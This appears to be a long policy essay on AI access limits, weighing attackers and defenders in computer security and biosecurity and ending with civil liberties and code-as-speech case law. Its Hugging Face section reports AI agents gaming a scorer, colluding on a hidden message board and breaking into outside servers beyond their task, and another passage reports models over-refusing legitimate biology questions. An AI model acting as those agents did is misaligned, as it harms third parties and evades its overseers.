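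The emphasis on uncertainty goes back to Bengio's 2023 essay, where he argued that AI systems trained in the usual way consider only one interpretation of reality when several are possible, while a Bayesian system weighs all the plausible ones. A guard that considers only the wrong interpretation may confidently approve a disastrous action, but one that gives even a 5% probability to an interpretation in which the action is harmful can stop it and ask a person.

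The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and doesn't show that a working Scientist AI could match the agents it is supposed to check. Bengio recognised in 2023 that an AI that can't act on its own has far fewer commercial uses, so companies have less reason to build one, and he wanted governments to provide much of the funding. A person or another AI would still have to act on the Scientist AI's answers. Relying on a person makes the defence slow, and another AI would need to be safe too. A careless owner could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by connecting it to tools, repeatedly asking it what to do next, and carrying out each answer automatically.

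Even without goals, a Scientist AI could share other systems' blind spots if it learned from the same public text. Its different design is a reason to hope that it would miss different attacks than the agents do. Researchers could test this the way Tieman and Markou compared existing models, before anyone depends on it.

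## Who gains in computer security when attackers and defenders both have AI?

No matter how safe and varied the defending systems are, they lose if stopping an attack takes far more resources than launching one. Computer security is the best field for examining this because attackers and defenders can use the same AI tools.

### When both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how the offence-defence balance changes when attackers and defenders both invest more in a conflict. Some earlier definitions treated the balance as a fixed ratio. On this view, an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences would need $6 million to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change as the amounts grow.

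Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a country building a wall along its border. An invader can go around half a wall, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. They think the defenders would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

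In conflicts like this, extra investment on both sides helps attackers at first, because they can exploit more gaps, and later helps defenders, who end up closing nearly all of them. But the shift to defenders happens only if they can eventually cover every point of attack, and in missile defence they probably can't. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target. If an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship and the ship fires ten interceptors, two missiles get through on average. With a hundred on each side, twenty get through.

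Software is more like the border. A program has a finite number of flaws, and an attacker cannot exploit one that the defender has already fixed.

### A hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a program with N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If they search independently, the attacker finds, on average, A × (N − D)/N flaws that the defender has missed. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds the same share x, the attacker finds 100x, the defender misses a share 1 − x of those, and an average of 100x(1 − x) stay usable.

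| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Still usable if users install every fix | Still usable if users install 60% of fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 41 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 40 |

If users install every fix, better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help defenders after that. When each side finds 90 of 100 flaws, the attacker still has nine usable ones on average, and may need only one. But getting that one takes much more work as the defender finds more flaws. To expect one usable flaw, an attacker has to find two if the defender has found 50 of the 100, ten if the defender has found 90, and all 100 if the defender has found 99.

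In the last column, by contrast, users install only 60% of the fixes. The number of usable flaws peaks at about 42 and hardly falls afterwards, because even perfect tools leave 40 open on the average computer. If users install half of the fixes or fewer, every improvement in the tools helps attackers.

The calculation assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better if the two sides tend to find the same ones. If both find exactly the same 50 flaws, a defender who repairs them all leaves the attacker none to exploit. Similarity between AI models therefore helps defenders when the attacker's model resembles theirs, although it hurts them when several defenders overlook the same attack. This gives defenders a reason to search their software with the open-weight models that criminals are likely to use, even if they also have stronger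 ones.

Before AI tools, attackers and defenders may have found few of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers would probably never have found the flaws that defenders discover, so looking for flaws does little for security. A later RAND Corporation analysis supported this argument, though not conclusively. The argument fits the top row of the table but not the bottom row. In the top row, a defender who finds 10% of the flaws takes away only one of the attacker's ten.

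The calculation also assumes that programmers add no new flaws while the search goes on. But they add code all the time, and even a repair can introduce a new flaw. Defenders reach the bottom of the table only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

### Who gets the better tool

The same calculation gives a rough idea of what access limits do and what their effect depends on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that existing tools find 50% of flaws and a new one finds 90%.

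| Who gets the new tool | Still usable if users install every fix | Still usable if users install 60% of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 35 |
| Everyone | 9 | 41 |
| All defenders and no attackers | 5 | 23 |
| The defenders of half the software and no attackers | 15 | 29 |
| Attackers only | 45 | 63 |

If users install every fix, releasing the tool to everyone is better than giving it only to vetted defenders, unless those defenders look after more than 80% of the world's software. A general release is better than no release only if users install more than about 71% of the fixes. If they install only 60%, a general release leaves people worse off, but even a patchy vetting programme is an improvement.

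The rows that exclude attackers describe a temporary situation, since open-weight models have been catching up within months. The bottom row is the outcome opponents of limits fear most, in which criminals steal or copy the tool while a provider's rules keep it from the people who would have repaired the flaws.

### DARPA's contest

The best public test of how many flaws AI can find and repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code, without human help, for flaws the organisers had planted.

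DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). CyberScoop gave the organisers' initial figures of 77% and 61%, which were based on a mistaken count of 70 planted flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and repaired 25%. The finalists took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair and spent about $152 per task.

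These results are impressive, but they would still leave an attacker with flaws to exploit. If he had the same tools and found exactly the same 54 flaws, 11 of them would have no repair. If he found 54 independently, about 17 would have none. Even the flaws with repairs would remain exploitable on each system until someone installed them there.

The contest was also easier than real life in some ways. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that the organisers made most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, and supplied test programs that gave the systems a way into the software. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11 of them, all in programs written in Java. According to CyberScoop, they repaired none of the six in C, an older language that much critical software still uses. But AI models have improved a lot since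 August 2025, so a new contest would probably produce better results.

The winning system, built by Team Atlanta, supports the case for variety. It combined several independent methods of finding flaws with eight repair agents that used different strategies. The runner-up, from the security company Trail of Bits, is more relevant to access because its designers avoided the most powerful reasoning models. They divided the work into small, well-defined steps and used AI only where conventional tools fell short. Defenders evidently don't always need a frontier model to do well, at least against flaws of this kind.

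All seven teams agreed to publish their systems as open source, so in principle a volunteer can use them to check her own code. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave each team $50,000 in credits for their language models during the final. A published system that depends on a hosted model may stop working for her if the provider blocks her requests.

### Fixes that nobody installs

A repair that an AI system writes in 45 minutes protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* quotes Jen Roberts, an official at the government health research agency that helped fund the contest, as saying that health care takes an average of 491 days, or about 16 months, to patch software. If defenders with the best closed models have four to seven months before open-weight models catch up, as AISI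 estimated, the average patch in health care arrives nine to twelve months after that lead has ended.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call such places "trailing-edge organizations". These organizations run old software, employ few security staff and install updates slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

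This neglect may have made financial sense. Murphy and Stone argue that vulnerable organisations far outnumber the skilled criminals who could attack them, so most have been left alone. Research they cite found that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average, and that the people able to do it stayed up to date for only about three years. Many targets weren't worth the effort. Suppose a break-in takes $5,000 worth of a skilled criminal's time and has a one-in-twenty chance of earning him $40,000. His expected earnings are $2,000, less than the cost of his time, so he doesn't attempt it. If AI reduces his costs to $500, the attack becomes worthwhile. AISI's simulated attacks cost less than $500.

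AI may also give organisations less time to install updates, because attackers can work out sooner how to exploit a flaw. Murphy and Stone conclude that slow organisations will have to become faster than today's best defenders. They expect many to act only after an attack does serious damage, since companies tend to increase their security spending after a break-in.

Some of these organisations get protection from others. Apple's customers benefit from Apple's spending on security, and a company that runs its services on Google's computers benefits from Google's. Google has used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and got it fixed before the faulty version was released. But a hospital with old or custom-built programs has to secure those itself.

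The people who review reported flaws can become a bottleneck before a fix exists. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, the security executive Jaya Baloo describes open-source projects overwhelmed by AI-generated reports of flaws. The maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, announced a month's break from reviewing reports so he could work on the software. Someone has to check which reports are genuine, and giving more people a flaw-finding tool adds to that work.

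Getting fixes to users may therefore matter more than deciding who gets the tools. In the example where everyone has a tool that finds 90% of flaws, the number of usable flaws falls from 41 to 17 if users install 90% of the fixes instead of 60%. That is fewer than the 23 that remain if all defenders and no attackers have the tool but users install only 60% of the fixes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

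The most detailed record of a real attack with AI on both sides comes from July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The model that did most of the damage was for internal use only, and OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public models to learn what its systems could do. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

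On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks set up a message board on one of OpenAI's internal services. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used it to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. On 11 July, agents began a large-scale attack on Hugging Face, which they thought might hold useful information about the test. About 700 agents eventually took part.

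The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in could not have improved their results. Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their assignment and joined in anyway, while others refused.

METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR says the company removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

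The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They exploited flaws that no one was previously known to have found, which is the case Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation covers. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models or software it offers the public.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these tests. It believes that doing so would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement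 on 21 July.

By then Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company detected the attack with help from an AI system that sorts security alerts. Its staff then tried to find out what the intruder had done by giving hosted AI models large amounts of material from the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

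The staff turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers. It helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They could see which passwords the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. No stolen passwords or other sensitive data left the company. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and started this work before the two companies' teams made contact.

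### What one attack can show about access

The attack came from a model that no outsider could use, so limiting public access to AI would not have prevented it. OpenAI's internal limits didn't prevent it either. The company later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT service, and the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. In this case, the public version was less dangerous than the restricted one, which lacked those safeguards.

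The case also shows that safeguards can block defenders during an attack. Refusals that depend only on the request stop investigators as well as criminals. Checking who is asking could solve this, and is one purpose of vetting programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. But a company needs approval before an attack happens, and it may not want to send its stolen passwords to another company's computers. Hugging Face advises defenders to keep a capable model ready to run on their own machines. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

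GLM-5.2 was good enough for this work even though it was less capable than the best closed models. AI helped more in the clean-up than in keeping the agents out. Understanding an attack from a complete record is easier than recognising and stopping it while it happens. The agents spent much of a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems, and the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

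It is hard to tell how much harm the quick analysis prevented. METR found that the attack lost momentum after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, so it may have been fading anyway. The intruders' aims were also unusual. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical report, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A gang that wanted to destroy data could have done it long before anyone finished an analysis.

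The case also doesn't show how often safeguards block defenders compared with criminals. A company can publish a complaint when a safeguard blocks its investigators, but criminals have no reason to report being blocked. Hugging Face could not have known if the same safeguard had also stopped a hundred attacks that week. Providers could roughly compare how often each group is blocked by checking a sample of blocked requests and who sent them.

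Most victims also have fewer resources than Hugging Face. In a comment below its disclosure, one reader asks whether organisations without powerful computers could use a much smaller model or would be defenceless. Another replies that GLM-5.2 runs on four small AI computers and that this "does not cost a fortune". Even if that is right, most hospitals lack the staff to set it up.

### Whom limits slow down

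Baloo believes that limits on AI models hurt security teams much more than attackers. Defenders never have enough time, money or staff, and they have to get new tools through a procurement process. Attackers rarely have these constraints. Large companies can make up for a missing tool by hiring people, but small firms and public bodies can't, so limits widen the gap between the two groups. She thinks the encryption export controls of the 1990s also mainly delayed defenders.

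Supporters of limits reply that restricting access leaves fewer people able to carry out serious attacks. Baloo gives a version of this argument when asked for the best case against her view. The main worry is that a capable model puts years of accumulated knowledge within reach of people who have none. Elite hackers who work for governments are less of a concern because they already have the skills. Limits can slow the spread of this knowledge and make attacks harder, even if they don't stop the most determined attackers.

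Murphy and Stone's analysis supports the reply. If a shortage of skilled criminals has kept most organisations safe, a tool that removes the shortage endangers them all, and keeping it from the public for even a few months postpones the danger. The delay most benefits slow organisations, which probably would not have used a frontier model to defend themselves anyway.

Baloo's argument is stronger for volunteer maintainers, small security firms and investigators in the middle of an attack, who would use the tool immediately. If a limit on access keeps the tool from these defenders, a hospital faces fewer attackers, but more flaws remain in the software it runs. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the additional fixes the hospital would have installed.

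One compromise would be to let everyone use AI to find and repair flaws but not to exploit them. Baloo objects that defenders can't decide which flaws are urgent without understanding how an attacker would use them. DARPA's contest gives her some support, because the organisers tested each repair against all the teams' demonstrations of flaws. Checking that a repair worked therefore depended partly on being able to trigger the flaw. But showing that a flaw can crash a program is very different from breaking into a company, and a provider could allow the first and block the second.

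Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Baloo is chief operating officer and head of security at Aisle, which sells AI tools that find and fix software flaws. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell restricted models to customers they approve, so limits on access can make those models more valuable.

Baloo expects defenders to gain more from AI over the next five years, but thinks attackers have the momentum now. Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis also predicts that attackers will gain first and defenders later, but doesn't say how long the first stage will last. A new tool that raises the share of flaws each side finds from 10% to 50% nearly triples the number an attacker can use, even when users install every fix. Raising the share from 50% to 90% cuts that number by almost two-thirds. Nobody knows which case better describes real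 software, because nobody knows how many flaws are left to find.

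## Can defensive AI stop a biological attack?

Biology is the hardest case for the defensive argument, which requires people to deploy defences before an attack does irreparable damage. A company can send a fix for its software to millions of computers within a day, even if some owners take months to install it. Nobody can protect human bodies that quickly, because after a biological attack someone has to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, design, test and manufacture a vaccine or treatment, and deliver it to people who are willing to take it.

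AI helps most with design. The table uses invented figures for a vaccine that takes 300 days.

| Stage | Days now | Days if AI makes design ten times faster | Days if every stage takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the outbreak and identify the cause | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Design the vaccine | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Test and approve it | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| Manufacture and distribute it | 170 | 170 | 85 |
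| Total | 300 | 291 | 150 |

Designing the vaccine ten times faster saves only nine days. To halve the total time, governments would also need factories ready and regulators who had agreed in advance to quicker trials. AI can help plan both, but researchers still have to wait to see whether volunteers fall ill or develop side effects. Meanwhile, an outbreak that doubles every ten days grows a thousandfold in 100 days.

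### Does biology favour the attacker?

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write cautiously that "one study suggests" attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it. The study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which Casey Aveggio and three co-authors published with the RAND Corporation in August 2025. It identifies five asymmetries, which Turner (2025) summarises in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, and the first four favour attackers.

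- A pathogen multiplies by itself once someone has released it, while vaccines and treatments have to go through every stage in the table.
- An attack might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions, year after year.
- People know of more than 1,500 human pathogens. An attacker needs only one, and also chooses the time and place.
- An attacker who fails can try again, but a single failure of defence could be catastrophic.
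- Defenders have more money, better facilities and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret. This advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes it easier to use.

The study describes these asymmetries without measuring them, so a count of four to one doesn't show how large the attackers' advantage is. Turner also notes that the study doesn't focus on AI, which makes it weak support for the claim that AI may increase that advantage.

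Defenders don't pay the full cost again for each attack, because much of what they buy also protects people against later attacks and natural epidemics. The cost asymmetry is therefore less decisive than it first looks. If defenders did have to pay in full each time, a cost ratio in the thousands would exhaust the resources of even a 99-to-1 majority.

Failed attempts also hurt the attacker, because each one gives the police another chance to catch them. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the median death toll of the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero. But the median is a poor measure of a risk that comes mainly from rare, very large events. If 99 attacks kill nobody and one kills a million people, the median is still zero, while the average is 10,000.

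Dario Amodei agrees that attackers have an advantage, writing in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" (quoted in the blog The Course Correct). He calls it "conceivable" that future technology could shift the balance in favour of defence, which is much weaker than predicting that it will.

The Course Correct objects to treating attack and defence as having a single balance, because the cost of each depends on who is fighting whom and over what. In its example, a country builds impenetrable walls to keep out its neighbours' armies. One neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them because it fears the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear and make an attack more likely. Vaccines could have a similar effect if a government secretly protected its own population first. Fear of the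 disease spreading back matters less for a lone terrorist, who may not care about it.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The case for limiting access assumes that AI would help people carry out attacks they couldn't manage otherwise. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

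The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a description of each goal, but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who used the internet without them (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first group's success rate to the second's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

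Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The group that had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

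The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Its planners had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models are also out of date. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Someone with a newer model, or more practice using one, might do considerably better. But the trial gave participants a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find, and used models without the safety filters that block dangerous requests.

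The trial does show that written tests can be misleading. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, but people in the trial who had o3 and several similar models rarely finished the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Watching someone handle equipment may teach a beginner more than reading about it.

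Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists can get more out of AI, because they recognise wrong answers and know what to ask next. If so, most of the benefit goes to defenders, since nearly all trained scientists are honest. But the few who aren't would also gain more than untrained attackers, and checking customers' qualifications would let them through.

### Known and novel weapons

Developers have set thresholds for biological and chemical risk, and add safeguards when a model might have crossed one. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added such safeguards to at least one model. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models had crossed the threshold, but treated them as if they had because they couldn't rule it out.

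In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that its models had reached its threshold for known weapons but not its separate threshold for novel ones. This is consistent with the trial, because Anthropic was assessing much newer models and also considering well-resourced attackers, whom it thought Mythos 5 could help significantly if it had no safeguards. But outsiders can't easily check the company's judgement, because laws and the danger of spreading harmful information restrict what researchers can test and publish.

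Defenders can stockpile vaccines against a known biological weapon and test for it specifically. If AI eventually helps people create new ones, defenders will need protection that works before anyone has identified the weapon.

Many of the specialised AI tools that biologists use lack safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study they cite found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Restricting a chatbot therefore doesn't stop people from misusing these other tools. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes Guerra, a member of a RAND team, who would let only legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. Axios points out that restricting public data could slow scientific progress.

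Existing safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander complains about how readily Claude Fable refused biology questions, though he says it has improved slightly. When a model refuses a researcher's question, she loses time she could have spent developing a vaccine.

### Did Zuckerberg exempt biology?

In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute claims that Zuckerberg "exempted biological threats" when he argued for a balance of power. Wroe thinks an approach that has to leave out the worst danger can hardly be trusted against more immediate ones, such as cyberattacks. He was responding to a week of publicity in July 2026 that included a Wall Street Journal article and, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz*, a New York Times interview.

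Zuckerberg's full essay, dated 10 August, contains no such exemption. He applies the same general rule to bioterrorism as to cyberattacks, that defenders must always have more power and resources than attackers. He also argues that giving people scientific capabilities should reduce the danger in the long term. But he wants to approach biological and chemical risk with "additional humility", because few precedents show how likely an attack is. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks.

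His proposals for biology differ from those for computer security, though. He asks AI laboratories to keep reducing the biological and chemical risks in their models. He wants governments to speed up the approval of new treatments and to restrict the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear, which is a form of the argument for waiting until a first small disaster.

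Zuckerberg claims that giving everyone the same superintelligence makes everyone safer in law and computer security, but he doesn't claim this about giving everyone a superintelligent biologist. For biology, he relies on controls over physical materials and on companies making their own models less dangerous, which probably means that the models will refuse some requests. His theory is therefore compatible with limits on what people can do with AI where a defence might come too late.

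But Wroe's conclusion about cyberattacks doesn't follow, because a strategy that fails where defence takes months can still succeed where it takes hours. Zuckerberg's caution about biology is a reason to judge each field separately, and Wroe would need other evidence to show that the strategy fails in computer security.

### Defences that don't limit AI

Some defences protect people regardless of which AI systems an attacker has. Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little concrete evidence on how well most of these defences would work against threats involving AI.

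One option is to screen orders for DNA. Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA already check whether an order matches a dangerous sequence, and they can also check who the customer is. This limits access to a physical product, as Zuckerberg recommends, and researchers with ordinary orders hardly notice it. But an attacker can buy from the least careful seller, so screening works best if every seller has to do it.

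The Washington Post opinion piece *AI just created a working virus. The U.S. isn't prepared for that* argues that screening can't flag a virus that has never existed. This is a serious problem for the future, but if Anthropic's assessment is right, current models mainly help with known weapons, which screening lists cover. The first virus whose whole genome was designed by AI infected bacteria, not people. AI might improve screening by estimating what an unfamiliar sequence does, instead of only comparing it with a list.

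Monitoring can reveal an outbreak before doctors recognise it. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an unsigned overview, describes the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that looks for genetic traces of any pathogen, including unknown ones. Earlier warning is valuable because outbreaks grow quickly. If infections double every ten days, 100 cases become 200 in ten days and 800 in 30. Health workers warned on day 10 instead of day 30 would have a quarter as many people to trace and isolate.

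AI can probably help most with detection, since the work is largely finding unusual patterns in huge amounts of data. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to improve detection and crisis response, but also to help attackers. False alarms are a difficulty. If 1,000 sites each test one sample a day and 0.1% of tests give a false alarm, officials get one a day on average. Even if AI cut the rate tenfold, they would still have to investigate about 36 a year, most likely without finding an attack. The methods exist, but a country can't rely on them until it has many sampling sites and staff who can act on a warning.

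During the Covid pandemic, scientists showed that they could design a vaccine within days of learning a virus's genetic sequence, so even a perfect AI designer could save little time at that stage. EA Crux Project reports that CEPI, an international coalition for epidemic preparedness, aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days in a future pandemic. AI could contribute more by finding treatments that work against whole families of viruses, which companies could test and stockpile before an attack. Until such treatments exist, the 100-day goal depends mostly on trials, factories and public trust.

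Cleaning indoor air is the defense that needs the least help from AI. Filters and germicidal lamps remove or disable airborne pathogens without anyone having to identify them first, so they work from the first day of an outbreak. According to EA Crux Project, one kind of lamp, which it describes as safe to use around people, disables more than 95% of airborne pathogens. That figure is optimistic for planning, because results in real rooms may be worse and people also infect each other at close range.

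How much cleaner indoor air protects people depends on how many buildings have it. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others on average, and cleaner air prevents 95% of infections in the buildings that have it. If half of all infections would otherwise happen in those buildings, each infected person still infects about 1.3 others, so the outbreak slows but keeps growing. It shrinks only if more than about 63% of infections would otherwise happen there. Like software patches, this defence does much more good once most people have installed it.

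Lamps that disinfect indoor air are available now, but fitting them in enough schools, offices and hospitals would take years. AI can suggest where to start, but it can't install the lamps or persuade building owners to pay for them. Cleaner air would also reduce ordinary colds and flu, which gives owners a reason to pay even if they think an attack is unlikely.

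## Which civil liberties do access limits restrict?

An access limit always restricts somebody, unlike a defensive measure such as cleaner air, which protects people without restricting what anyone may read, ask or publish. Different limits restrict different liberties, so a good objection to one may not apply to another.

| Access limit | Speech and inquiry | Privacy and anonymity | Equal treatment |
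|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing weights | Developers can't publish their work, and outsiders can't study or alter it | People who would have run the model privately have to use a provider's computers | People whom no provider serves get nothing |
| Hosted use with refusals | Every user loses the same answers | Little changes, unless the provider keeps records to enforce the refusals | The rule is the same for all but affects some occupations more |
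| Vetted access | Unapproved people lose answers that others get | Applicants have to say who they are, and often what they are working on | The check may exclude people because of their nationality, income or employer |
| Internal use only | The public can't use the model | The public gives up no data | Only the company's staff have access |
| Monitoring of users or their computers | People may avoid sensitive questions | Someone else can read or scan what they write | It depends on whom the monitors watch |

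### What users and developers lose

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most countries have ratified, protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information. Developers impart information when they publish model weights, and users seek and receive it when they ask a model questions. Blocking questions about hacking therefore affects a novelist researching a plot as well as a thief. If the answer is in a library book, the novelist loses the time it takes to find it, but if only the model could have worked it out, she can't get it at all.

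People ask AI systems about illnesses, debts and quarrels, so a log of someone's conversations reveals far more than a list of their purchases. Providers keep these logs to spot misuse. If they also check users' identities, anyone who steals or subpoenas the records can find out who asked what. Fear of exposure can stop people from asking. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that fewer people read terrorism-related Wikipedia articles after the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

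Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer avoids both the log and the identity check. A ban on publishing weights therefore reduces people's privacy, even though the ban itself involves no data collection.

Vetted access is unequal by design because it is meant to treat dangerous people differently from harmless ones. It becomes unfair when it sorts people by something that has little to do with danger. A conviction for computer fraud is relevant, but nationality is weak evidence of what someone intends. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the US order of June 2026 excluded foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". It therefore applied to a German security engineer living in Boston but not to an American convicted of computer fraud. Checking people's employers is more informative, since a hospital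 can vouch for its staff, but it excludes a volunteer who maintains free software alone. Prices also exclude people, without anyone having to judge them dangerous.

US law treats limits a company sets itself differently from limits the government imposes. The First Amendment's protection of free speech restricts the government, not private companies. If Anthropic decides on its own to block a question, the user can try another company but has no constitutional claim. If the government orders the block, both the user and Anthropic may have one.

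### When computer code counts as speech

The American dispute over AI models goes back to the 1990s, when the government classed strong encryption software with weapons and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish the source code or the paper describing it, and he sued (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

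Programmers write and read source code, which another program must translate into object code before a computer can run it. In 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of judges on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Bernstein's source code was speech because cryptographers use such code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel gave no opinion on object code. The ruling is the most famous one behind the slogan "code is speech," but it has no legal force. The court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they did, letting Bernstein post his work.

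The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code. A professor wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It did not decide whether the export rules were lawful, and sent the case back for "intermediate scrutiny", which a restriction passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary.

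A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that code can count as speech because programmers communicate through it. The court still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

The most important recent ruling is the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), in which a company challenged a state law against giving unlicensed people the computer files for printing firearms. The judges held on 12 February that the First Amendment covers code only when the use in question expresses or communicates ideas. They borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it. Courts must now ask what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with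 whom and why, and what the code communicates.

The company lost because it had not explained what its files expressed and had turned down a chance to add those details. The court therefore never decided whether files for printing guns are speech. The New Jersey law also resembles vetted access, since licensed manufacturers may still receive the files, and the company now screens visitors to its website.

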